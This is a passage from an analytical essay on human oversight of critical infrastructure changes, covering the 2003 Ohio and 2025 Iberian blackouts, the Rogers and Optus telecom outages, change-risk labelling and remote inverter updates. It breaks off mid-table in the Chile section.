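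FirstEnergy's failure was harder to notice. Its alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14, and the control system had no alarm for such a failure. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. The system moved everything, including the stalled program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the IT staff, who restarted the first server at 15:08. They saw that all the expected processes were running and believed that they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. The IT staff had not told the operators about the failures and did not ask them whether the alarms were working again.

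Meanwhile FirstEnergy lost three major lines. Each of them touched an overgrown tree while its load was still within its emergency rating.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages already declining | Last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | No alarm |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rating | No alarm |
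| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips at 88% of its rating | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line trips for good at 93% of its emergency rating | No alarm |
| 15:42 | Smaller lines are overloading | An operator tells IT staff that the computers are not updating |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star line trips and the blackout starts to spread | Operators know of some losses but have not declared an emergency |

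### Warnings by telephone

American Electric Power, the neighbouring utility that owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line, called FirstEnergy's control room at 14:32 to ask about the line's first trip, but the operators had seen no sign of it. American Electric Power called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the substation, and the operator replied that without an alarm there seemed to be no problem. Misled by FirstEnergy, the utility dismissed its own correct reading as a "fluke" a minute later.

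From 15:35 the calls came faster. Power station operators reported voltage spikes, another FirstEnergy control centre asked what had happened, and MISO called about a possible overload. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant rang several times, and warned at 15:46 that the plant would not stay connected much longer. FirstEnergy's staff began to suspect a fault, but thought it was on the local distribution network or on someone else's system. At 15:56 PJM, another regional coordinator, told them that their Sammis–Star line was overloaded, but they still blamed American Electric Power.

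FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting accurate measurements for most of this time and sending them to its neighbours. The operators could have checked the lines by going through the displays one at a time, but they took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. The students in Skitka's flight simulator made a similar error, missing events that their computer aid had not announced. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) holds the operators partly responsible because they went more than 90 minutes without a new alarm before suspecting a failure.

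The operators were also poorly equipped to combine the information they had. They rarely shared what callers had told them, they kept separate handwritten logs, and one operator sat across the hall from the others. The room had no wall map showing which lines were out. The operators all held NERC certification, but they had never trained for a major emergency on a simulator.

### Whether an hour was enough

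The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. This was about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. If the operators had known about the first line failure at 15:05, they would have had an hour to make the cut. NERC's criteria required them to return the grid within 30 minutes to a state in which it could survive another failure.

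The operators recognised a possible emergency only at about 15:45, which left them 21 minutes. If they needed 15 minutes to understand the situation, the lower end of the usual range for an unfamiliar emergency, and 5 minutes to disconnect customers, they would have finished with one minute to spare. Five minutes may be optimistic, since FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and its plans involved sending staff to switch them off in rotation. The calculation shows that the cut would have worked. It is harder to know whether a well-informed operator would have blacked out parts of two cities to prevent something that had not yet happened.

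American Electric Power and PJM had better information and saw the overload on the Star–South Canton line. They began arranging to cut 350 MW of power trades, but such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, and these would barely have reduced the overload. Neither organisation knew that the Hanna–Juniper line had already tripped.

A rule requiring human approval would have helped little here, because nobody proposed a harmful action for the operators to reject. If a program had recommended one, they would have judged it using the same incorrect information. MISO had a tool that monitored important routes for overloads, but after 15:05 it still treated the Harding–Chamberlin line as available, so it gave no warning that losing the Hanna–Juniper line would cause an overload. An operator who used it to check a switching plan would have gotten a result based on the same error.

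Supervision by exception would also have failed, since it relies on software to report the exceptions. One remedy is a separate timer that sounds if the alarm program doesn't send it a test signal every minute. In Ohio it could have alerted the operators about 50 minutes before they lost the first of the three lines.

The case for automatic protection is stronger. Some grids in the north-eastern United States, Ontario and the west had schemes that automatically disconnected customers when voltage fell too low, but northern Ohio had few automatic safeguards beyond underfrequency relays in some places. However, an automatic relay also started the cascade, by disconnecting the Sammis–Star line when it responded to low voltage and high current as if there were a short circuit.

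### Reactive power and high voltage

The blackout in Spain and Portugal involved excessively high voltage. Most of continental Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) lines between 380 and 420 kV, because excessive voltage can damage equipment. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between parts of an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. A surplus in an area raises the voltage there, and a shortage lowers it.

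A transmission line produces reactive power whenever it is energised, and absorbs more of it as it carries more current. Lightly loaded lines therefore tend to raise the voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* notes that this is expected on sunny days, when solar panels on local networks meet much of the nearby demand, so less power flows through the transmission grid.

Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. A reactor is either on or off, so its effect comes in steps. A conventional generator can adjust its reactive power continuously and automatically as the voltage changes.

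Spanish rules required most wind and solar farms to work differently, with a fixed power factor. Their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output:

reactive power absorbed = power output × tan(arccos(power factor))

At a power factor of 0.98, a group of solar farms producing 500 MW absorbs about 102 megavars of reactive power. If the farms stop producing, the grid also loses this absorption, and the voltage rises. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) calls the Spanish arrangement unusual and reports that almost all grids with a large share of renewables abandoned it ten to twenty years ago. EPRI is a research institute, but the review was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with a stake in the dispute over blame.

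### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, with no single root cause. The voltage had been unsteady since the morning. EPRI reports that it changed at one point by about 45 kV in five minutes, and that some large customers' protection equipment disconnected them.

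Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's findings, describes two oscillations, or repeated swings in power and voltage. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 swings a second, and the panel traced it to power electronics in southern Spain. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, at 0.2 swings a second, as large areas of the European grid swung against one another.

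The Spanish and French operators had an agreed procedure for oscillations. They reduced Spain's exports, reconnected transmission lines within Spain and switched a direct-current link with France to a fixed power flow. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says that this last measure has worked very well over the years. The oscillations died down, but the countermeasures also raised the voltage. With lower exports, Spanish lines carried less power and absorbed less reactive power, while the reconnected lines produced more of it. EPRI adds that the operators reduced exports by cutting renewable generation, which also reduced the reactive power those plants absorbed.

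The voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so the operators disconnected shunt reactors to raise it. Within ten minutes, by EPRI's count, they switched out 17 reactors, switched in 5 lines and changed voltage setpoints on the direct-current link twice. Contingency analysis typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so at best it would have produced about two results while the operators made these 24 changes. The public reports do not document which analysis tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or how they performed. Over the morning, operators took more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage, and switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours.

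Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, identifies the direct cause of the blackout as overlooked interactions between the oscillations and voltage stability. This kind of error is hard to catch with an approval step. If a second operator had been asked whether reconnecting a line would help damp the oscillation, they could correctly have said yes. To object, they would have needed to know how reconnecting it would combine with the other actions to affect the voltage ten minutes later.

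### The last 90 seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was below 420 kV. It then began to rise at many places at once. Power Magazine gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise; large renewable plants are reducing output by about 500 MW in total |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
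| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, shuts down |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage higher and tripped more plants. Rooftop solar inverters also switched off because of the high voltage, and homes then drew more power from the local networks. The resulting changes in flow left parts of the transmission grid more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further.

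ENTSO-E reports that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, which left about 42% available. Operators had disconnected some of that remaining capacity minutes earlier to counter low voltage. To reconnect a reactor, an operator had to notice the voltage rise, decide which reactor to use and carry out the switching. Only 57 seconds passed between the start of the rise and the first large trip. For much of that time the voltage was still within its permitted range, and the operators had just spent half an hour dealing with low voltage.

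The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This suggests that connecting the reactors sooner would have helped, but does not establish that the unused reactors alone would have been enough.

### What the Spanish operators could and could not see

The operators also lacked a live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. Several conventional plants were not absorbing as much as they should have. According to a Spanish government report described by Strategic Energy, one unit supplied reactive power when it should have absorbed it.

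The rule for checking generators was too coarse to reveal such problems in time. EPRI explains that a plant complied if it met its requirement in 75% of five-minute samples over an hour, so it could miss three of the 12. The collapse took 84 seconds from the first rise in voltage to the loss of the last link, and could have fallen between two samples. A plant might therefore have met the rule for the hour and still failed to control the voltage during the collapse.

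Rooftop solar was largely invisible to the control rooms. Local network companies had no actual production data for installations below 1 MW, so Red Eléctrica could not have obtained that data from them.

The operators did have some important information much earlier. EPRI listened to recordings, supplied by Endesa, of calls between Red Eléctrica and the local network operator in the south-west. Red Eléctrica's staff said that the south was short of plants able to control voltage, and that the market's ranking of plants by cost was an obstacle to starting more. The recordings do not show whether they believed they had the authority to depart from that ranking. One of the ten units scheduled for voltage control had also become unavailable the evening before, and nobody had replaced it.

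This looks like a weakness in b, the term in r × d × b for the chance that a recognised problem is stopped in time. The staff saw at least part of the problem, and there may have been time to start fast hydroelectric plants. EPRI asks why the staff did not start them and finds no answer in the public reports. The recordings are not enough to establish what the operators considered, because they cover only some of the conversations and came from a company with a stake in the matter.

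### Automatic reactors

Power Magazine summarises one of the panel's recommendations as a call for grid operators to control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes it more cautiously, saying the industry should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. The panel's recommendations, which are voluntary, also include letting operators see their reserves of reactive power in real time and having wind and solar farms respond directly to voltage wherever possible.

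The argument for automation is strong because the action is simple and the time is short. Engineers would still have to choose a voltage threshold and a delay. With no delay, a reactor might switch on and off with every swing of an oscillation. If the voltage had to stay high for, say, ten seconds, brief peaks would not trigger the reactor, but it could still switch on during a rise like the one in Spain, as long as the threshold was low enough. A threshold just below the level at which power plants disconnect would leave too little time. Engineers would have to test the values in simulations that included both oscillations and a rapid rise in voltage.

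### Protection that made the collapse worse

Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. The panel found that many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and others disconnected without a delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

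Spain's voltage limits made this more dangerous. Its regulator allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV on occasion, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. A correctly set plant could therefore have a margin of zero or 5 kV. With the upper limit of 420 kV used in Portugal and most of Europe, the margin would have been 15 or 20 kV.

Where the voltage was measured also mattered. Several renewable plants near Granada shared a transformer between the 400 kV grid and their own 220 kV network. EPRI thinks the voltage on the 400 kV side was probably still within limits at the first trip, but had risen too fast for the transformer to adjust, which left the voltage on the 220 kV side too high. A plant owner could have set its own protection correctly and still lost its connection because of a device someone else owned.

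It is uncertain how much of the collapse was due to premature trips. According to Modern Power Systems' account of the panel's earlier factual report, the voltage was 435.4 kV at the time of the first Badajoz trip, and the reasons for both trips there were unknown. pv magazine reports that, in the final report, the experts still could not determine the cause of some disconnections because of gaps in the data. Several plant owners said they had no fault records to give them.

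When plants disconnected during the Iberian outage and the frequency fell, underfrequency relays cut off customers. These relays are the grid's last line of defence and they worked as intended, but they were designed to deal with low frequency, not high voltage. Shedding demand also reduces the load on lines, which can raise the voltage, and EPRI says this may have made the overvoltage worse. However, T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits protective devices with keeping the loss of synchronism from spreading further into Europe.

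The reactors that nobody had time to connect are an argument for automation, and the protection settings that somebody should have corrected long before are an argument for human review. The two arguments are compatible. Automatic reactors might have kept the voltage below the level at which badly set plants tripped, but only if they acted before those plants tripped. Correct settings would have given any countermeasure more time. The panel wants grid operators to verify these settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, since it may be a sign that a plant is wrongly set.

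### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica, by contrast, maintained in June 2025 that its reactors and capacitors had operated correctly and that the grid had been within its limits before the first oscillation. It also said that the later events went beyond the single failures a grid must be able to survive. In its view, generators had a duty to control voltage dynamically, and reactors that switch on or off could not make up for the generators' failure to do so. After the panel's final report, the company declared, "Red Eléctrica did not fail," and said that the report had found no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout.

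The power companies blame Red Eléctrica. A study commissioned by their association, aelēc, and described by Strategic Energy (2025), attributes the blackout to insufficient capacity to absorb reactive power and poor management of the system.

The panel does not assign liability. Its members included one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, although experts from unaffected Austrian and Hungarian operators led it, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel found that conventional generators provided less voltage control than expected, which supports part of Red Eléctrica's case. Its findings on manual switching and narrow voltage margins support part of the other side's case, though the regulator had allowed those margins.

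The legal dispute matters less for the design of human oversight. Even if generators caused the shortfall, Red Eléctrica's operators needed to see it in time to call on other plants. If the shortfall came from Red Eléctrica's own planning, a reviewer could have caught it the day before.

### Which decisions leave time for approval

A person can usefully approve an action only if they can notice the problem, understand it, decide and act before damage occurs. The two blackouts show roughly how much time is available.

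| Decision | Time available | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a power plant's overvoltage protection | Usually days or longer | Engineers review it before use |
| Replacing a voltage-control unit lost the evening before | Overnight | Planners decide |
| Making Ohio's grid secure after the first line tripped | 30 minutes under the rules, 60 before the cascade | Operators decide, if they know about the trip |
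| Damping an oscillation | A few minutes | Operators follow a plan that engineers have tested for side effects |
| Connecting reactors as Spain's voltage rose | 57 seconds before the first large trip | Equipment acts automatically |
| Stopping the cascade after the Granada trip | 22 seconds before the loss of synchronism | Equipment acts automatically |

Planned switching is one of the slower decisions. An operator who wants to take a line out for maintenance can wait for a simulation and a colleague's opinion. Switching during an oscillation is harder to classify, because waiting and acting without knowing the consequences are both risky. EPRI describes this as a trade-off between speed and security. Operators can ease it by approving a sequence of actions and a condition for stopping in advance. For example, they might allow lines to be reconnected to damp an oscillation only while enough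 reactors remain ready to absorb the extra reactive power. Software could check that condition within seconds, as long as its data on the reactors came from working instruments and someone would find out if those instruments failed.

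## Are the changes labelled routine really low risk?

Engineers who review a planned change usually have days to think about it, far longer than Spain's operators had when the voltage rose. But in most large organisations, whether they see the change depends on its risk class, which therefore largely determines r, the chance that a harmful change reaches a reviewer. Supporters of human approval also depend on such labels, since someone has to decide which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

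Two telecom companies, Rogers in Canada and Optus in Australia, provide unusually detailed public accounts of changes that were given the wrong risk label. Like utilities, they run large networks of remote equipment whose behaviour depends on stored settings.

### Why organisations sort changes

South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *Change Enablement Process Standard 2024 V1.3* (2024) gives typical definitions. A "standard" change is approved in advance because it follows an accepted procedure and its risk is low and well understood. A "normal" change needs a risk assessment and approval before it goes ahead. Many organisations also have an emergency class for urgent repairs, which staff may carry out first and review afterwards. On a grid, replacing a failed meter with an identical one could reasonably be a standard change, but altering the voltage at which a wind farm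 disconnects could not.

Organisations sort changes because reviewers have limited time. Suppose a utility makes 200 changes a week and its reviewers can spend 80 hours on them. If they divide the time equally, each change gets 24 minutes. If the utility pre-approves 160 changes, the other 40 get two hours each. Suppose also that reviewers recognise 20% of harmful changes in 24 minutes and 70% in two hours, and can block any change they object to.

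| Arrangement | Harmful changes that get a review | Harmful changes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Brief review of everything | 100% | 20% |
| Long review of 40, with good labels | 90% | 63% |
| Long review of 40, with labels assigned at random | 20% | 14% |

With these invented numbers, sorting is better than a brief look at everything as long as the labels send at least 29% of harmful changes to the reviewers. This threshold is low, so the case for sorting is strong. But the calculation treats all harmful changes as equally bad. The labels could easily meet the threshold and still mark the one change that can bring down the whole network as routine.

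### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Rogers' mobile, home telephone and internet services went down across Canada for about 26 hours, disconnecting more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' report for the Canadian telecommunications regulator, traces the failure to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade.

The upgrade concerned the core of the network, where routers direct traffic between customers, the internet and other companies. Routers do this by consulting lists of routes, which they share with one another. The failure developed as follows:

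1. Distribution routers, which sit between the customers' connections and the core, had access to the very long list of routes for the whole internet. A policy filter stopped them from passing that list on to the core routers.
2. At 4:43 in the morning, staff deleted the filter while tidying up the distribution routers' configuration.
3. The distribution routers began sending the full list to the core.
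4. The core routers ran out of memory and processing capacity, and within two minutes they began to fail.

A limit on the number of routes that a core router would accept could have prevented the failure, but Rogers had not set one.

Rogers rated the first phase of the upgrade as high risk and later ones as medium. By the sixth phase the rating was low, because the company's algorithm lowered it after earlier phases succeeded, without accounting for the danger of the new change. The low rating meant that staff did not have to give the change extra scrutiny, seek approval from more senior people or test it in a laboratory. Xona Partners considered the rating contrary to industry norms, under which any change to the kind of filter altered in phase six deserves close scrutiny and a laboratory test.

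A high risk rating might not have stopped the change. A laboratory test would have revealed the problem only if the test network held close to the internet's full list of routes. With a few hundred routes, the core routers would probably have kept working, and the change would have passed. Rogers also had a process for auditing changes, but it did not flag the deletion.

Undoing the change took much longer than making it. Rogers's engineers normally reached their equipment through the core network, which had failed, and they relied on Rogers phones to talk to one another. They had also made several changes that night and did not know which one to reverse. It took them about 14 hours to find the cause.

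The company has since set overload limits on its core routers, built a separate network for managing its equipment and increased its laboratory testing. It also has a new algorithm for rating risk, which would have put the deletion in a "restricted" class that requires a stricter audit and senior approval. That is reassuring but not surprising, because anyone designing an algorithm after an outage will make sure it catches the change responsible. Xona Partners cautioned that the algorithm's quality would become clear only once it was in use. A laboratory test of a change can now lower its risk rating, which does look like a clear improvement, because such a test is much better evidence than the success of a different change the week before.

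### Optus, 18 September 2025

At Optus, people assigned the misleading labels. The company's contractor, Nokia, was upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter traffic between networks. The first 15 upgrades succeeded. While preparing the sixteenth, Nokia's engineers caused an outage of about 14 hours that blocked many calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales.

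Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a business executive. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, published a detailed account of her findings. An Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the firewall as a precaution, which meant locking a gateway that carried calls. Engineers should have redirected the gateway's traffic before locking it, but Optus did not clearly ask for this in its request to Nokia. Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that left out this step, although a newer procedure had been used at the same exchange weeks earlier.

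Three Nokia employees reviewed the outdated procedure before the work began, according to Optus's evidence to a Senate inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*. None noticed the missing step. A missing step is harder to spot than a wrong one, because every line may look correct. To catch it, the reviewers would have had to compare the document with the newer version or know the network well enough to expect the step.

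Engineers with that knowledge might have seen the plan if it had been labelled differently. Nokia classified the change as both "urgent" and "no impact", which let it bypass a deeper engineering review. Schott found this combination unjustified. Planning had been under way for six weeks, which suggests the change was not urgent. The equipment inventory also listed the firewall as low risk, so the change did not go to the senior board that examines dangerous ones.

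Alerts began within minutes of the lock. Nokia's engineers attributed the first one to the planned work and treated it as normal. Optus opened its own incident and asked Nokia whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated further. A change that really has no impact should not set off alerts, so the first alert was evidence that the label was wrong. The engineers also overlooked a rise in failed calls when they checked the result.

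The failure was easy to miss because ordinary calls were soon rerouted and only emergency calls kept failing. Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total, which hid a problem confined to some regions. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls and passes them to the emergency services, saw nothing unusual in its own systems. The missing calls had never reached it. Five customers told Optus's call centre that they could not get through, but the staff did not pass this on. Optus started testing emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service rang in the early afternoon. Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* puts the end of the outage at 2:34 pm.

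Of 605 emergency calls, 455 apparently never connected. Optus has linked the outage to two deaths, fewer than the four in early reports, and coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority has taken Optus to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it (ACMA, 2026). Each breach carries a maximum penalty of A$250,000, so the total could in theory reach A$251 million. The allegations are unproven. They concern whether calls got through, so the court could decide the case without ruling on how Optus and Nokia classify changes.

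In November 2023, a "routine software upgrade" at Optus had already cut off ten million customers and kept more than 2,100 emergency calls from connecting, according to *Significant changes made one year nationwide Optus outage*, from Australia's Minister for Communications.

### Careless people or a weak control

Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, told senators that the 2025 outage was a "totally personnel failure" and not a failure of design or controls (Information Age, *Deadly wrong Optus grilled over fatal Triple Zero outage*). Optus's chairman, John Arthur, said at a hearing in February 2026 that the company had controls but staff had not followed them (TelSoc, *CommsDay Story of the Week*, 2026). Schott similarly attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and discipline.

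Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a blog post by a software engineer, criticises her review for blaming individuals without finding out how they normally work. One of the ten mistakes she lists is that engineers used the wrong procedure, but they were correctly following the document their colleagues had chosen and approved. The review also doesn't explain why Nokia picked the 2022 procedure or why "no impact" seemed right to whoever entered it.

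The post's claim that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow the process is too strong. Some engineers, for instance, missed a planning meeting they were supposed to attend. The criticism of the labels is persuasive, though. If entering "no impact" is enough to avoid the deeper review, that review works only when the entry is correct. Nobody checked the entry here, which is a weakness in the control however careless the person who made it may have been.

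The "no impact" label may also have been an innocent mistake. It would have been fair for six earlier upgrades in the programme, which involved the same type of firewall, because engineers did not isolate the equipment or lock a gateway in any of them. Someone may have kept the usual label after the plan changed. If so, a rule that any change to the plan cancels its label would help more than a reminder to be careful.

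Optus intends to impose financial penalties and dismiss some staff, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. That could make staff label changes more carefully, but also less willing to admit doubt. Schott thought that poor morale in Nokia's offshore operation might discourage staff from challenging errors. Optus has made more promising changes to its monitoring, and now places about 2,000 test calls to Triple Zero every day, region by region.

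### What a run of successes proves

Rogers's algorithm lowered its risk rating after five successes, and Optus had already had fifteen. A simple calculation gives an idea of how strongly such a record supports a low risk rating.

Suppose every change in a series has the same unknown chance of failing, and that before the first change every value from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n successes in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 successes is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a series with n successes will continue with another, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The rest is the chance of failure:

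chance that the next change fails = 1/(n + 2)

The true failure rate could be considerably higher than this average. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate, p, at which n successes in a row would still occur at least 5% of the time. It is found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Successes in a row | Chance that the next change fails | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
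| 5 | 14% | 45% |
| 15 | 6% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1% |

After five successes, Rogers's record was compatible with a failure rate of almost one in two. It would take about 300 successes to show with the same confidence that fewer than one change in a hundred fails.

The uniform prior is arguably far too pessimistic, because nobody at Rogers would have started the upgrade believing that the first phase was as likely to fail as to succeed. If experience with other upgrades suggests a failure rate of 1%, and that experience is given the weight of 100 earlier changes, the formula becomes 1/(100 + n). The estimate is then 1% at the start, 0.95% after five successes and 0.87% after fifteen.

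This answers the complaint about pessimism, but five successes still don't justify the algorithm's move from high risk to low. They leave a substantial risk if the engineers knew little beforehand, and they add almost no evidence if the engineers already had good reason to expect success.

Both calculations also assume that the changes are alike. Rogers's first five phases did not include deleting the filter. At Optus, the harm came from locking a gateway before the upgrade itself, a step the engineers had not taken in any of the six upgrades on that type of firewall. In both cases, none of the earlier successes included the step that mattered. The security company CrowdStrike likewise took confidence from earlier successful releases before a faulty update in July 2024 crashed millions of computers.

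A long run of similar changes to a grid may be little evidence that the next one is safe. Suppose that during a calm month, a manufacturer changes the settings that control how its inverters at fifteen solar farms respond to a voltage dip. All fifteen farms keep producing power, so the manufacturer records fifteen successes, even though no dip has tested the new settings. Many apparently trouble-free days at South Australia's wind farms before the 2016 storm probably didn't test their settings either. When a setting matters only during a disturbance, a utility should count the disturbances the equipment has come through rather than the updates it has accepted.

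### What a sound label would rest on

A change that is unlikely to fail is still high risk if the failure would be enormous. A 1% chance of cutting off 12 million customers amounts to an average of 120,000 customers losing service, compared with 70 for a 14% chance of cutting off 500. Rogers's sixth phase would have deserved a high risk rating even if its engineers had been right that it would almost certainly work.

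The label should also depend on how quickly people could notice the harm and undo it. Optus's change was easy to reverse, but almost 14 hours passed before anyone understood that there was something to reverse. Nokia then restored service within about 15 minutes of being asked. Rogers knew at once that something was wrong, but the failure had cut its engineers off from the equipment they needed to repair. An engineer who describes a change as reversible should be able to name the measurement that would reveal the harm and a way to reach the device that would still work after a failure.

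Past success belongs in the assessment as well, provided that the earlier changes were similar and something tested them. Applied to four examples, these criteria might give the following labels:

| Change | Worst plausible effect | Notice and reversal | Relevant successes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting Rogers's filter | Loss of all services nationwide | Noticed at once, about a day to restore | None | High |
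| Locking Optus's gateway | Emergency calls fail in several regions | Could go unnoticed for hours, then minutes to reverse | None | High |
| New voltage settings for thousands of inverters | Sudden loss of generation in a disturbance | Unnoticed until the disturbance, then too late | Only those that a disturbance has tested | High |
| Replacing a failed meter with an identical one | One missing or wrong reading | Noticed and reversed within hours | Many | Routine |

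People can imagine a disaster following from almost any change to a grid. If utilities labelled changes by the worst effect anyone could think of, nearly all of them would be high risk and reviewers would be back to 24 minutes for each one. Utilities can avoid some of this by limiting the damage a change can do. If Rogers had set an overload limit on its core routers, it could have treated the deletion of the filter as less dangerous, because a mistake would probably not have brought down the core. A limit that inverters enforce locally, or a staged rollout that starts with a few devices, can justify a lower label in the same way. Each limit that works leaves reviewers with fewer changes to examine closely.

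Some changes should have a minimum risk label that no record of success can lower. For a utility, these would include changes to protection settings, to the limits themselves and to anything that many devices share. A program can apply this rule by checking which settings a change touches, so the label doesn't depend entirely on the judgement of the person who wants to get the work done. The program will miss any dangerous setting that isn't on its list, so an unexpected alert during a change labelled "no impact" should stop the work until someone has reconsidered the label.

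## Who can see and stop a remote change to field equipment?

Rogers and Optus at least owned the networks they were changing. On a grid, one company may write an inverter's software, a household or investor may own the inverter, and a local network company may connect it. The system operator has to keep the grid stable if the inverter operates incorrectly. Any of them could in principle check a remote update, but sometimes only the manufacturer knows one is under way.

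### The path of an update

An update to the voltage settings of rooftop inverters typically follows this path:

1. A technical standard or the network company sets the required values.
2. The manufacturer turns them into a list of parameters for each model and tests the list on its own devices.
3. Its servers send the parameters over the internet to inverters in people's homes.
4. Each inverter stores the new values and reports them back.
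5. The next disturbance on the grid shows whether the inverters behave as intended.

At a large solar farm, the owner or a maintenance contractor usually schedules the work, and the connection agreement may require the owner to inform the network company. The table shows common arrangements, which vary by country and contract.

| Party | Who tells it | Power to refuse | Means of verifying the result |
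|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Nobody needs to; it prepares the update | Complete | Reads the stored values back |
| Owner of a large plant | Manufacturer or contractor | Usually, by contract | Tests on site, records of disturbances |
| Household | Perhaps a notice in an app | Little in practice | Sees only whether the panels produce power |
| Network company | The owner, if the agreement requires it | Can object, but seldom has a way to block the transmission | Inspections and samples |
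| System operator | The owner of a large plant, if the rules require it | Can demand a study of a major change | Measurements during disturbances |

Reading the values back confirms that an inverter has stored them, but not that they are correct. If the manufacturer has misread the standard, every inverter will have the wrong values but may still report success. The network company is better placed to catch this mistake because it knows which values it asked for. But if it learns about the update only afterwards, its chance of preventing harm depends on finding the error before the next disturbance.

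### Hawaii, 2015

Older standards required solar inverters to switch off at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. This did little harm while solar power was rare, but by 2015 about 12% of residential customers on Oahu had rooftop systems. If a tree fell on a wire, many of these systems could switch off together and make the disturbance worse.

The local utility Hawaiian Electric and the manufacturer Enphase agreed to widen the limits beyond which the inverters disconnected and to lengthen the delays before they did so. Enphase then sent the new settings to about 800,000 microinverters, each of which serves a single solar panel. IEEE Spectrum reports that this took one day and that the devices were on Oahu, where they accounted for roughly 60% of the distributed solar capacity. Greentech Media's *Can Microinverters Stabilize Hawaii’s Shaky Grid?* gives the same number for the whole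 state.

Changing the settings remotely saved a lot of time. Judging from Greentech Media's figures, Hawaii had about 30,600 Enphase systems. If 15 technicians had each visited eight systems a day, visiting them all would have taken 255 working days, and many homes would have kept the old settings for most of a year.

The same speed gave Enphase a great deal of power over the grid. Together the microinverters could produce up to 140 MW, compared with 180 MW for the state's largest fossil-fuel power station. Enphase's chief executive, Paul Nahi, said the company could update firmware and control the inverters from its headquarters in California. He also said it often had more insight into the grid's performance than the utility did. He was promoting his product, but the claim is plausible for local networks, since Enphase's servers contacted every device every five minutes.

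Hawaiian Electric took part in this change, so it knew about the new settings and could have objected to them. Neither account mentions a technical lock that would have stopped Enphase from sending different settings without the utility's agreement. The review depended on the two companies cooperating, which worked well in this case.

A mistake in the new settings could have caused the grid to lose up to 140 MW in the next disturbance. Enphase could have limited the risk by first updating 1% of the microinverters, or about 1.4 MW. But a week without a disturbance would not have tested the settings, so Enphase would also have needed to test sample devices under artificial disturbances in a laboratory.

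### Chile, 25 February 2025

A much smaller intervention led to a blackout of Chile's entire national grid. The line involved, owned by the company InterChile, has two 500 kV circuits and was carrying about 1,800 MW from the north of the country towards the south. The system operator, the Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional (the Coordinator), reconstructed the events in *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025).

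| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:35 | InterChile reports that a communications module serving the main protection of both circuits has failed, and that the backup is fully working |
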